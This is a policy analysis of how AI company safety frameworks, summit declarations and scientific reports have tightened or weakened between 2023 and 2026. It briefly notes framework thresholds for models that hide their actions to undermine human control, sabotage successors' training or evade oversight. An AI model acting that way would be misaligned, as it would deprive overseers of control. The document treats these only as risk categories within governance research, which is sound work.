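The reviewer was one of seven experts who graded nine companies for the institute's AI Safety Index in July 2026. The index covers 37 indicators in six areas and uses evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (an A is worth 4.0), followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32), while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since December 2025, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The grades also cover matters such as whistleblowing and military contracts. For frameworks alone, the highest grade was a B-minus, which Anthropic received.

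The index's most important finding for a ratchet is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement. The companies' own documents support the index's finding to different degrees.

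**Anthropic's** revision clearly fits, although its old promise had an exception and two conditional duties to delay remain.

**Google DeepMind** weakened its wording in stages. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 said that if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. The next version, archived as AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), said that a response plan might involve a hold. The sentence about a hold does not appear in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September, or in the version of April 2026.

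One reviewer described these pause commitments as effectively voided, which is fair for development but too strong for deployment. In both recent versions, the company releases a model that has crossed a critical threshold only after an internal body has accepted the case for its safety. The company explicitly does not apply this condition to further development. A separate security condition covers development, but the company can meet it by matching the security that others give to similar models. The security condition may be why METR still credited the company in December 2025 with conditions for halting both development and deployment.

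**OpenAI** began with a fixed rule, which METR quoted in 2024, that it could deploy only models with a risk score of "medium" or below after safeguards, and continue developing only those scored "high" or below. According to the index, the updated framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do. SaferAI quotes a line that makes OpenAI's leaders responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". It also found that OpenAI had dropped an earlier commitment to a dedicated team effort to look for new kinds of risk. METR credited OpenAI with both halting conditions too, so its pledge appears to have weakened but not disappeared.

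The case against **Meta** is the weakest. One reviewer writes in the index's discussion of safety frameworks that Meta "has also backslided on pause commitments", but doesn't cite the wording that changed. Elsewhere, the index praises Meta for explaining more about how it identifies risks. METR also credited Meta with both halting conditions.

The framework texts therefore show clearly that two companies loosened their commitments. There is good evidence that a third did too, but it is uncertain whether the fourth did. Some of these companies said in 2026 that they would support a joint pause, but none offered to pause before the others.

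### When a company's safeguards depend on its rivals

Some of the weakened pledges contain clauses that tie a company's duties to what its competitors do. These clauses can raise or lower standards, depending on which competitor the company must compare itself with.

Suppose three companies have filters that block 90, 70 and 50 per cent of attempts to get help with a weapon. A rule could let each company lower its filter to the level of its weakest rival's, or require it to match its strongest rival's.

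| Company | Blocked at the start | If each falls to its weakest rival's level | If each matches its strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Average | 70% | 50% | 90% |

Company C can bring the others' filters down without changing its own. If a fourth company then enters the market with a filter that blocks 20 per cent, their frameworks would allow A, B and C all to drop to 20 per cent. A company might still keep a better filter for the sake of its customers or reputation, but its framework would no longer require it to.

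If the newcomer had accepted the matching rule, it would have to reach 90 per cent; if it had not, it would have no effect on the others. Once all three have reached 90, the rule also discourages any one of them from loosening its filter alone, because that company would fall below its rivals and break its promise. They could still all loosen their filters together, or delete the rule.

Most of the actual clauses are closer to the first rule. Google DeepMind explained in 2025 that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low", and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps this reasoning. SaferAI found no such provision in the February 2025 version. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat, so Meta could stay below the threshold if a rival had an equally dangerous model. Anthropic's old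 exception worked in a similar way.

Companies have a reasonable argument for these clauses. If company C already helps anyone who asks, company A's strict filter prevents less harm and may drive customers away. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies. But every company can use this argument at the same time, and each one that loosens its safeguards gives the rest another reason to follow.

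Anthropic's new promise to match better safeguards resembles the second rule, but it has large gaps. It applies only if there is strong evidence that a rival's measure is significantly better and Anthropic can copy it at similar or lower cost. Even then, Anthropic does not have to delay a model while it catches up. If Anthropic were company B and the only one to make this promise, it might rise to 90 per cent while C stayed at 50. The average would then be about 77 per cent instead of 90. If A's filter would cost Anthropic twice what it cost A, the promise would not apply and nothing would change. Williams and Freund want other companies to adopt the same promise, which would make it much more effective.

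### What has become stricter

Companies have also tightened their frameworks, mostly by covering more risks and publishing more about them. Google DeepMind's first version covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and models that act autonomously. By September 2025 it had added chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It had also extended its safety checks to some models it uses only internally.

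The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework added earlier thresholds, which a model reaches when it could cause significant but not yet severe harm. One covers models that can understand their situation and hide their actions well enough that they might seriously undermine human control. In 2025, the company called its approach to this danger "illustrative only". The company must now periodically assess the risks of any model that reaches the threshold, taking into account the model's use inside the company. It also recommends stronger security than before for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The extra measures may include background checks and dedicated teams to watch for insider threats.

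*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's team, calls this update a meaningful improvement. It also calls the definition of the new threshold vague and notes that the framework does not identify who can block a release. The same revision slightly loosened another commitment. The company had promised to update the framework at least once a year, and now promises only to review it that often.

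Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework added the danger that a model might sabotage the training of its successors, but removed radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as references to cyberattacks, which had never been a formal category. Yet in the first half of 2026 the company restricted access to its Mythos model because of its unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. A company can be more cautious than its framework requires, but outsiders cannot count on that caution in future.

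Disclosure has improved most clearly. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must estimate the overall danger from its models, explain why the benefits justify it, and disclose when a model poses significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai were revealing more about how they assess risks. By July 2026 five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached, so legislation may explain some of this progress.

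### Who has to agree to a change

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what has changed. At Google DeepMind, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review each new version. Neither company has a stricter procedure for loosening a rule than for tightening one, and neither needs outside consent. By contrast, a government that wants to relax an ozone limit needs the support of most of the other Parties.

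Anthropic used this freedom in a small way in 2024. Its policy required it to test its models every three months, and it reported that it had finished one round three days late. In the next version of the policy, it extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushed tests were less reliable. The change may well have been sensible, and outsiders know about the delay only because Anthropic disclosed it, but the company did loosen a deadline that it had missed.

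## Whether the summit declarations have become stronger or weaker

Governments can retreat from a summit declaration even more easily than a company can rewrite its safety framework. Because each host starts a new text, a government that has lost interest in an earlier promise can leave it out of the next declaration. Nobody has to repeal the old text, and there is no change log to explain the omission.

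Critics of the series call this dilution. The word is only useful if readers can check it against the texts, so here it means any of four changes:

- weaker verbs, as when governments move from resolving to do something to taking note of it;
- fewer named severe risks;
- deadlines that disappear;
- the loss of key states, above all the United States, China and the United Kingdom.

### Four declarations side by side

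The table compares the Bletchley text published by the UK government, the Seoul ministers' statement reprinted by the Australian government, the Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade (2026). The number of New Delhi endorsers comes from the later count by India's foreign ministry.

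| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical verbs | "resolve", "as appropriate act" | "plan to collaborate" | "note", "keep addressing" | "take note", "recognize" |
| Severe risks named | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | None | None |
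| Dated promise on frontier AI | To meet again in 2024 | Threshold proposals before the Paris summit | None | None |
| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
| Missing from the three key states | None | China | United States, United Kingdom | None |

Verbs are the least reliable of the four tests. At Bletchley, governments "resolved" four times, but mostly to cooperate, support research and keep talking, which is hard to fail at. In Seoul, they used the softer "plan to" for a much more specific task. But the wording had changed too much by New Delhi for greater specificity to explain it. In that declaration, governments took note of something six times, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that it exists without endorsing it. They also used the word "voluntary"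 ten times, while the Bletchley declaration, which was no more binding, did not include it at all.

Seoul was stronger than Bletchley on risks. Ministers dropped Bletchley's references to cybersecurity and disinformation, but described the risks from weapons and the loss of human oversight precisely enough for someone to test a model for them. The Paris statement has a short paragraph on "Trust and Safety" that mentions only one risk, to "information integrity". The New Delhi declaration has a section on secure and trusted AI, but never uses the words "safety", "frontier" or "risk".

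The Paris text ends with a list of upcoming events that includes a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum in Thailand, but not the next summit in the governments' own series. In New Delhi, governments looked forward to "continued cooperation" without giving a date.

The leaders who met in New Delhi changed little of the declaration's wording. A revised draft that reached EU governments on 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final version. Any references to severe risk in earlier drafts had therefore been removed at least a week before the summit.

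The declarations became stronger on two of the tests between Bletchley and Seoul, but lost China's signature in doing so. The Paris declaration reversed both gains.

### The promise to set shared thresholds

The ministers' plan for shared thresholds was the most important thing to disappear. The Seoul commitments leave each company to set its own. If governments had agreed, for instance, how much help with a biological weapon is too much, every company could have measured itself against the same limit.

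The ministers' statement worded the plan for shared risk thresholds cautiously, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, went further, describing countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Governments later fell short of the ambition in the statement, but they broke a promise only if the press release described the agreement correctly. Still, they had set themselves a task and a date, so anyone could check in February 2025 whether they had done it.

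The Paris statement does not mention thresholds. In it, governments commended the first two summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", which most naturally refers to the companies' pledges.

The obvious place to develop the proposals was a working group on AI governance that prepared the Paris summit. It included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, and met for seven months. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, mentions safety frameworks among the many subjects within the group's scope, but not thresholds for severe risk. The group spent its time mapping the whole field of AI governance to find gaps and overlaps. It discussed how to make different countries' standards compatible but reached no conclusion. It also compiled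 a review of existing initiatives, which the rapporteurs decided not to publish because they could not verify what the organisations had told them.

Officials may have worked on thresholds in private, but neither declaration since Seoul presents any result, sets a new date or explains why the plan lapsed.

There are some good excuses for the missing proposals. The British government that co-hosted Seoul lost an election in July 2024, Donald Trump returned to the White House three weeks before the Paris summit, and France had chosen a much wider agenda. The task was also difficult, as Anthropic found with its own thresholds. But these were reasons to postpone the work and announce the delay. The ozone treaty has a committee for missed targets, while the AI summits made nobody responsible for following up on the proposals.

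The lapse affects companies too, because the summits have given them no international agreement with which to align their own thresholds.

### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

Neither the US nor Britain explained at first why it had not signed the Paris declaration, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). The reasons they later gave were nearly opposite.

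Britain objected partly because the text did too little. A Downing Street spokesman, quoted in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, said it did not reflect British policy "on opportunity and security" and denied that the decision not to sign had anything to do with the Americans. Two weeks later, in an answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Vallance (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text did not offer "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal adequately with harder questions about national security.

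The United States objected to the whole direction of the talks. Vice President J.D. Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, and *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) called his remarks a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. LBC mentioned reports that American officials disliked the statement's wording, which reportedly included references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". The speech is better evidence of American policy than these reports, but it does not show which sentence, if any, made the statement unacceptable.

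A year later, Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Britain's endorsement is odd because Vallance's objections apply at least as strongly to this text. It offers no practical clarity on global governance, and it treats security as a property of AI systems without discussing national security. British ministers may have expected less of the declaration because it was less ambitious. They may also have been reluctant to refuse a second time, especially once the Americans were going to endorse it.

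### The American and Chinese positions in New Delhi

The United States gave its endorsement without changing its position. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office and led the American delegation, told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He welcomed the series' move from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but suspected that the new names were largely cosmetic. He said that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He also criticised the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance for its "general atmosphere of fear".

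Kratsios said that policy frameworks, some of them regulatory, are necessary to earn the public's trust, but that governance "must be local". He offered other countries American technology, financing to buy it, volunteers to help install it, and an initiative on standards for AI agents.

Brookings' commentary *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the endorsement may show some openness to voluntary cooperation. That is plausible, and the summits have never offered anything more than voluntary cooperation. But the United States had to give up very little to endorse the declaration, which speaks of "respecting national sovereignty". Downs and his co-authors warned that agreement is easy to reach when a text requires little, so their argument would lead one to expect the United States to return.

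China, by contrast, signed at Bletchley, took part in Seoul without signing, and signed again in Paris, as Xinhua's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025) reported. In New Delhi, its vice minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, presented President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. He called on countries to carry out a UN resolution on helping poorer states develop AI and said they must deal with the risks together. According to I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University, one of its scholars was the Chinese expert in the working group on resilience and efficiency and made detailed suggestions for the summit's final documents.

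The Chinese government wants international governance of AI, preferably through the UN, while the American government wants none. The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only ones both governments have signed. China never signed the Seoul ministers' plan, which is the most specific thing governments have written on severe risk. The United States did sign it, but under an administration that left office before the plan's deadline.

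### What companies promised in New Delhi

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments were the first new set of company promises at a summit since Seoul. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

Companies hold detailed records of how people use AI, and governments mostly do not. In one commitment, reported by Fortune, companies agreed to analyse these records and publish the findings in anonymised, aggregated form. A labour ministry might learn from the results, for example, that accountants were handing whole tasks to AI while nurses were only using it to look things up.

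The other commitment is to strengthen evaluations in more languages and cultural settings. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it the first of its kind and attribute it to years of research and advocacy, but note that it is non-binding.

These promises draw partly on earlier summits. The Seoul ministers had recognised that methods for safety testing should take account of "cultural and linguistic diversity", and the Paris statement called for better shared knowledge of AI's effects on work. The multilingual commitment could also improve safety if companies used it to check whether their safeguards work as well in Tamil as in English. But neither New Delhi commitment makes the Seoul promises stricter. They do not cover thresholds, safety frameworks or halting a dangerous model, so a company could fulfil both while abandoning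 its safety framework. Neither commits the five big companies, all of which signed in Seoul, to report on what they promised there.

### The case for going broad first

The same events can also be read more hopefully. The Bletchley signatories included three African countries: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The Indian embassy's list for New Delhi, which is slightly shorter than the final one, includes twelve African countries. Most of the new endorsers have no frontier developers, so they have little reason to send a minister to a meeting about thresholds. They care now about access to computing, skills and models that work in their languages. If those subjects bring them to the summits, they can take part when governments return to severe risks, and any rules they help to write will have more legitimacy. Bernauer and colleagues found that treaties with vaguer obligations do attract more members.

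Governments may also have moved safety work to more specialised forums. Brookings cites the international network of safety institutes and a reporting scheme run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for companies that follow the G7's code of conduct on AI. Safety also remained on the margins of the New Delhi summit, where Brookings and another group hosted a side event on the science of frontier AI safety. A member of the Chinese delegation attended.

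Part of this case is convincing. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had endorsed the declaration within days of the summit. It is hard to argue that these countries should have no say in how governments manage AI.

The raw numbers make the summits look more successful than they were, however. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, report 600,000 recorded participants in New Delhi and 100 at Bletchley, while the other Brookings commentary puts the Indian figure at 300,000 and calls the event more of a trade show than a policy conference. Alanoca and Okolo also report complaints that the New Delhi summit clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and that the organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day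 the chief executives of big technology companies attended. Signatory counts need similar care, because Digital Watch's copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face alongside governments.

A more serious problem is that the newcomers joined a different agreement. The New Delhi declaration does not refer to Bletchley or Seoul, so the countries that endorsed it accepted nothing from either. By contrast, a country that joins the Montreal Protocol accepts the schedules that earlier members have already tightened. It would have been easy to invite the newcomers to sign the older declarations as well, since New Zealand had already been able to sign late.

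The order of events also doesn't fit a strategy of bringing in many countries first and deepening their commitments later. The 27 countries in Seoul had started work on deeper commitments, which a larger group then set aside. Governments could still return to that work with more countries involved, but so far they have not said in writing that they intend to.

The specialised forums do not fully replace the summits either. The network of safety institutes began with nine countries and the EU, without China. Brookings also found that safety discussions in New Delhi mostly showed how hard it is to test models whose abilities outgrow existing benchmarks. Technical bodies can improve the tests, but ministers will still have to decide how much risk to accept.

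### How the series is organised

Promises can easily disappear because each host government assembles its own summit staff, who then return to other work. The intervals between summits are also growing. Seoul came six months after Bletchley, Paris nine months after Seoul and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will open sixteen months after New Delhi.

In January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues published a memo from Oxford on how to give the summit series more structure. The contributors included Yoshua Bengio, several Chinese scholars and a researcher at Google DeepMind, though not all of them endorsed every recommendation. The table compares their main proposals with current practice.

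| Feature | Current practice | Proposal of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Ad hoc choice | Countries bid, with regions taking turns and a decision two years ahead |
| Agenda | The host decides | A core group keeps a multi-year plan for advanced AI; the host sets the rest |
| Staff | A new team for each summit | A small lasting team, joined by the host's own staff |
| Participants | The host decides | A core group for advanced AI and a wider group for its public benefits |
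| Meetings | Summits at growing intervals | Annual summits, with technical and ministerial meetings in between |

The two-track format is the most important of these. Track 1 would cover governance of the most capable models. The memo suggests fifteen countries and the EU as possible members, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, with leading AI companies as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover how AI can serve the public. A host could then make its summit as broad as it liked without pushing frontier AI off the agenda. The memo cites the Montreal Protocol's clearly defined scope as one reason the protocol succeeded.

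Three of the proposals would have helped the Seoul ministers' plan. A permanent staff would have kept the plan on file. A meeting in late 2024 could have asked for the draft thresholds while there was still time to finish them. Under a troika, in which the past, present and next hosts work together, South Korea would have had a formal role in preparing the Paris summit.

Even under the memo's proposals, France could have kept thresholds out of the declaration, because each host would have "final authority" over what its summit delivers. A secretariat can remind governments of a promise but cannot make them keep it. Of the three parts of a ratchet, the proposals would provide scheduled review and perhaps some of the route to stricter terms, but almost nothing to prevent backsliding.

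Velasco and colleagues recognise that structure has drawbacks. Presidents and prime ministers put effort into a summit partly because they can shape it, and governments might stay away from a body with fixed rules. The informal model also produced the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul commitments within seven months. But that depended on hosts who cared about and understood frontier safety, and the memo warned that later hosts might not.

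In July 2026 Velasco and colleagues found the series as informal as before and repeated most of these proposals. One improvement was that governments now knew who would host the summits up to 2028.

### Who might check the old promises

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies, researchers and civil society, has offered to do part of a secretariat's job. In *Building Momentum*, it promised to track progress on the commitments from every summit, so that people can see what governments and companies agreed and "exactly where we stand on implementation". It also planned regular calls from spring 2026 to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts.

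This public record would make it more embarrassing to drop a promise quietly. But Partnership on AI cannot require governments to provide documents, and it would be reviewing a Paris statement that it signed itself. Its tracker will be most useful if it covers the promises that later declarations left out as well as those that governments still mention.

The Swiss government could also put a review on the official programme. Its published priorities for Geneva do not include checking what became of earlier commitments, but the second, the conditions for trustworthy and responsible AI, leaves room for one. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the government expects to spend nearly six million francs organising the summit. Sponsors may contribute, but must have no influence over the strategy, the official agenda or the political results.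 This rule addresses a complaint about New Delhi, where Alanoca and Okolo thought industry had set much of the tone. Fabiola Gianotti, the government's delegate, will recruit senior participants and encourage any initiatives that come out of the meeting. She will have no say over the summit in the United Arab Emirates a year later unless the two governments decide to work together.

### The UN's Global Dialogue

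The UN has meanwhile started a process that does not depend on a host's enthusiasm. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments agreed to create a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the General Assembly set its terms in August 2025. All UN members can take part to discuss cooperation and share experience on civilian AI, but they cannot negotiate binding rules there. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the General Assembly scheduled the second for New York in 2027.

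Because this mandate comes from the General Assembly, a country that hosts a session cannot rename the Dialogue or replace its subject, as hosts of the AI summits have done with theirs. The Dialogue is therefore more stable than the summits, but it covers much more. Each two-day session must divide its time between frontier AI, development, human rights and access to technology. The 27 governments in Seoul did not agree on thresholds, and nearly 200 would find it harder.

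The Dialogue also has to work with little American support. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General called on the opening day for a global system of AI governance, five months after Kratsios rejected the idea in New Delhi. But the UN has copied the ozone treaty more closely than the summits have in one respect, by setting up a scientific panel along with the Dialogue. IISD reports that the panel presented its findings to governments at the first session.

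## Scientific reports and their link to decisions

The scientific panel that reported to the UN in July 2026 was the second international body of its kind for AI. The summit series already had its own report, which governments requested at Bletchley and which has kept appearing while later hosts dropped other promises. Both reports are meant to give governments a common account of what AI can do and how dangerous it is, but what governments must do in response is much less clear.

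### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Britain, as host of the Bletchley summit, commissioned the report and appointed Yoshua Bengio as its chair. According to the current edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of over 30 people writes the report and sends early drafts to outside specialists. A full draft then goes to companies, civil society groups, senior researchers, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers consider the comments and make the changes they think appropriate.

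A government's nominee can therefore point out a mistake but cannot veto a sentence. The writers do not recommend policies. For example, they can report that a safeguard often fails, but cannot say that governments should require a better one.

An interim report came out in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit. Two shorter Key Updates followed later that year. The first update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published by the British technology department (DSIT), explains in its foreword that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The second, on safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. A third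 full edition does not yet appear to have a date.

The report's future depends heavily on Britain. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that Britain will provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". That promise has no fixed term or stated budget. A year later the secretariat was still in the UK AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A British government that lost interest could presumably end its support as easily as France dropped the plan for shared thresholds.

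The 2026 edition has broad support from other governments. Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. But the United States, which had backed the 2025 edition, declined to back this one, as Bengio confirmed.

### What the 2026 edition found, and who had to respond

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is meant to help governments with the "evidence dilemma", which arises because AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks emerges. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

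The ozone negotiators had a similar problem in 1987 and dealt with it by setting modest limits and a date for reviewing them. Acting early is less risky when governments know they can correct the rule a few years later. A scheduled review is therefore useful even to a government that doubts the evidence, as long as the review can loosen the terms as well as tighten them.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, says that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, which it describes as an expansion of industry commitments. The report's second Key Update (2025) had found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled that year. These figures are encouraging, but a count of updates includes revisions that remove promises as well as those that add safeguards. For example, Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision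 counts as an update even though it dropped the sentence about putting a model on hold. The 2026 edition also notes that most risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are starting to make some practices legal requirements.

The finding on cyberattacks became firmer between the two full editions because, by February 2026, there was more evidence of attackers using AI in real operations, including groups associated with states. The chair's office added that an AI agent had placed in the top 5 per cent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, and that underground marketplaces were selling ready-made AI tools to less skilled attackers. Much of the evidence about real attacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses, which outsiders cannot fully check, although companies have little to gain from announcing that criminals use their products.

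Nobody was obliged to respond to this finding. The New Delhi declaration, published later that month, did not use the words "risk" or "safety". India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had praised "dangerous capability thresholds and 'if-then' safety commitments" in a foreword to the report, but his government's summit produced neither.

Companies were also free to ignore the finding. Three weeks after it was published, Anthropic removed the references to cyberattacks from its framework in a new version. The company later restricted access to its Mythos model, but did so at its own discretion. The closest thing to a duty was the Seoul promise to keep monitoring whether safeguards are adequate, and each company judges their adequacy for itself.

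### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its forty members in February 2026 for three-year terms. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The members first met in March and wrote their preliminary report in three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

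The UN's AI panel is working much faster than its climate panel, the IPCC. The IPCC takes six to seven years over each assessment, partly because it reviews its drafts so extensively, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. When the United Nations (2026) released the AI panel's preliminary report on 1 July, it announced that the first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

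The panel covers more subjects than the International AI Safety Report, including schools, farming and human rights, but its mandate excludes military AI. Its members warn that capabilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. They counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary commitments by developers, and found that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured. Without such measurement, they write, governance risks "becoming symbolic". This concern applies to company safety frameworks, since outsiders can read the promises but usually cannot see whether companies keep them.

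Like the Safety Report, the panel does not recommend policies. The co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's work, according to Brookings. *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), adds that the panel will not set rules or enforce standards.

In July 2026, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned the panel's independence. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not disclose how much they gave or on what conditions, and does not publish its members' financial interests. The secretariat belongs to a UN office with its own policy aims. The researchers also thought the report smoothed over disagreements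 that its mandate requires it to document, and relied on evidence from AI developers while warning against developers assessing themselves.

Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this proves that donors or companies influenced the text. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the panel. Most of the problems have simple remedies, such as publishing members' interests, pooling donations, and printing competing views side by side.

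Independence from governments is harder to judge. CFR reports that during the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Tucker and his co-authors think the IPCC's sharpest independence problem is that governments approve the summary of each report line by line. But this practice may also help, because a government will find it awkward to dispute a sentence in a negotiation after approving it. Governments have approved nothing in either AI report, so they can praise the science and still ignore it.

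The agreement between the two reports is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the second report is not an independent check on the first. Bengio leads both bodies, two of the Safety Report's senior advisers sit on the UN panel, and the panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for its account of the evidence dilemma. The findings of both reports may well be right despite this overlap.

### The ozone panels and the AI reports compared

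The ozone treaty's expert panels also leave decisions to governments. The main difference from the AI reports is that the treaty ties the panels' work more closely to those decisions.

| | Ozone panels | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Article 6 of a binding treaty | A political agreement at Bletchley | A General Assembly resolution |
| Timetable | At least every four years, as the treaty requires | About once a year, by custom | Every year, under the resolution |
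| Technical and economic feasibility | One panel studies substitutes and their cost | Chapters on safeguards, but none on what a limit would cost industry | A planned brief on how well governance instruments work |
| Who receives the findings | Parties who can adopt binding limits | A summit that can issue a declaration | A Dialogue that cannot negotiate binding rules |

The AI reports come out more often than the treaty requires the ozone panels to report, which suits a faster-moving subject. The UN panel also has a firmer mandate than the Safety Report, since the General Assembly would have to change its own resolution to stop the panel's annual reports. But a resolution does not bind governments as a treaty does, and the panel still needs donors.

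Neither AI body assesses what is technically feasible and at what cost, as the ozone treaty's technology and economics panel does. If governments wanted to require security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, they would need to know whether any developer could build it, how soon, and for how much. So far Anthropic has answered part of this question itself, by citing RAND's doubts about whether this is feasible when it stopped promising such security. RAND may be right, but governments should not have to learn what is feasible from a company whose obligations depend on the answer. An official panel could study the question without breaking its rule against recommendations, because estimating what a standard would cost is not the same as recommending it.

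The last row of the table matters most for a ratchet. Suppose the ozone panels and the AI panels both reported tomorrow that existing limits were too weak.

1. Under the ozone treaty, any Party could propose a stricter schedule, and a later meeting could make it binding on all of them.
2. For AI, the writers would present their findings at the next summit or Dialogue. The host of a summit would decide whether the declaration mentioned them. Governments would sign or decline to sign, and each company would decide whether to change its own framework.

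The ozone Parties do not have to tighten controls in response to a scientific finding either. But the finding goes to a meeting that can act on it, and a government that wants to ignore it has to do so in front of the others. Donors could fix the other weaknesses in the table by paying for an annual report or a feasibility study, but neither donors nor scientists can give a summit the power to bind its participants.

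The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may lose even the audience it has now. It must present its annual report to the Global Dialogue, and according to its *Preliminary Report* page, the next one will inform the May 2027 session in New York. But participants in a discussion hosted by Brookings noted that the General Assembly has so far mandated only that one further session, although the panel members' terms run until 2029. Unless governments extend the Dialogue, the panel could finish a report in 2028 with no meeting at which to present it.

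The reports have had some indirect influence. The same participants said that California's frontier AI law draws on the International AI Safety Report for its public reporting rules, and that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. If so, the report has given lawmakers in both places a shared vocabulary, which is an achievement for a document with no legal force. But each legislature chose what to borrow and when, and neither has to revisit its law when a new edition comes out.

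### The network of AI safety institutes

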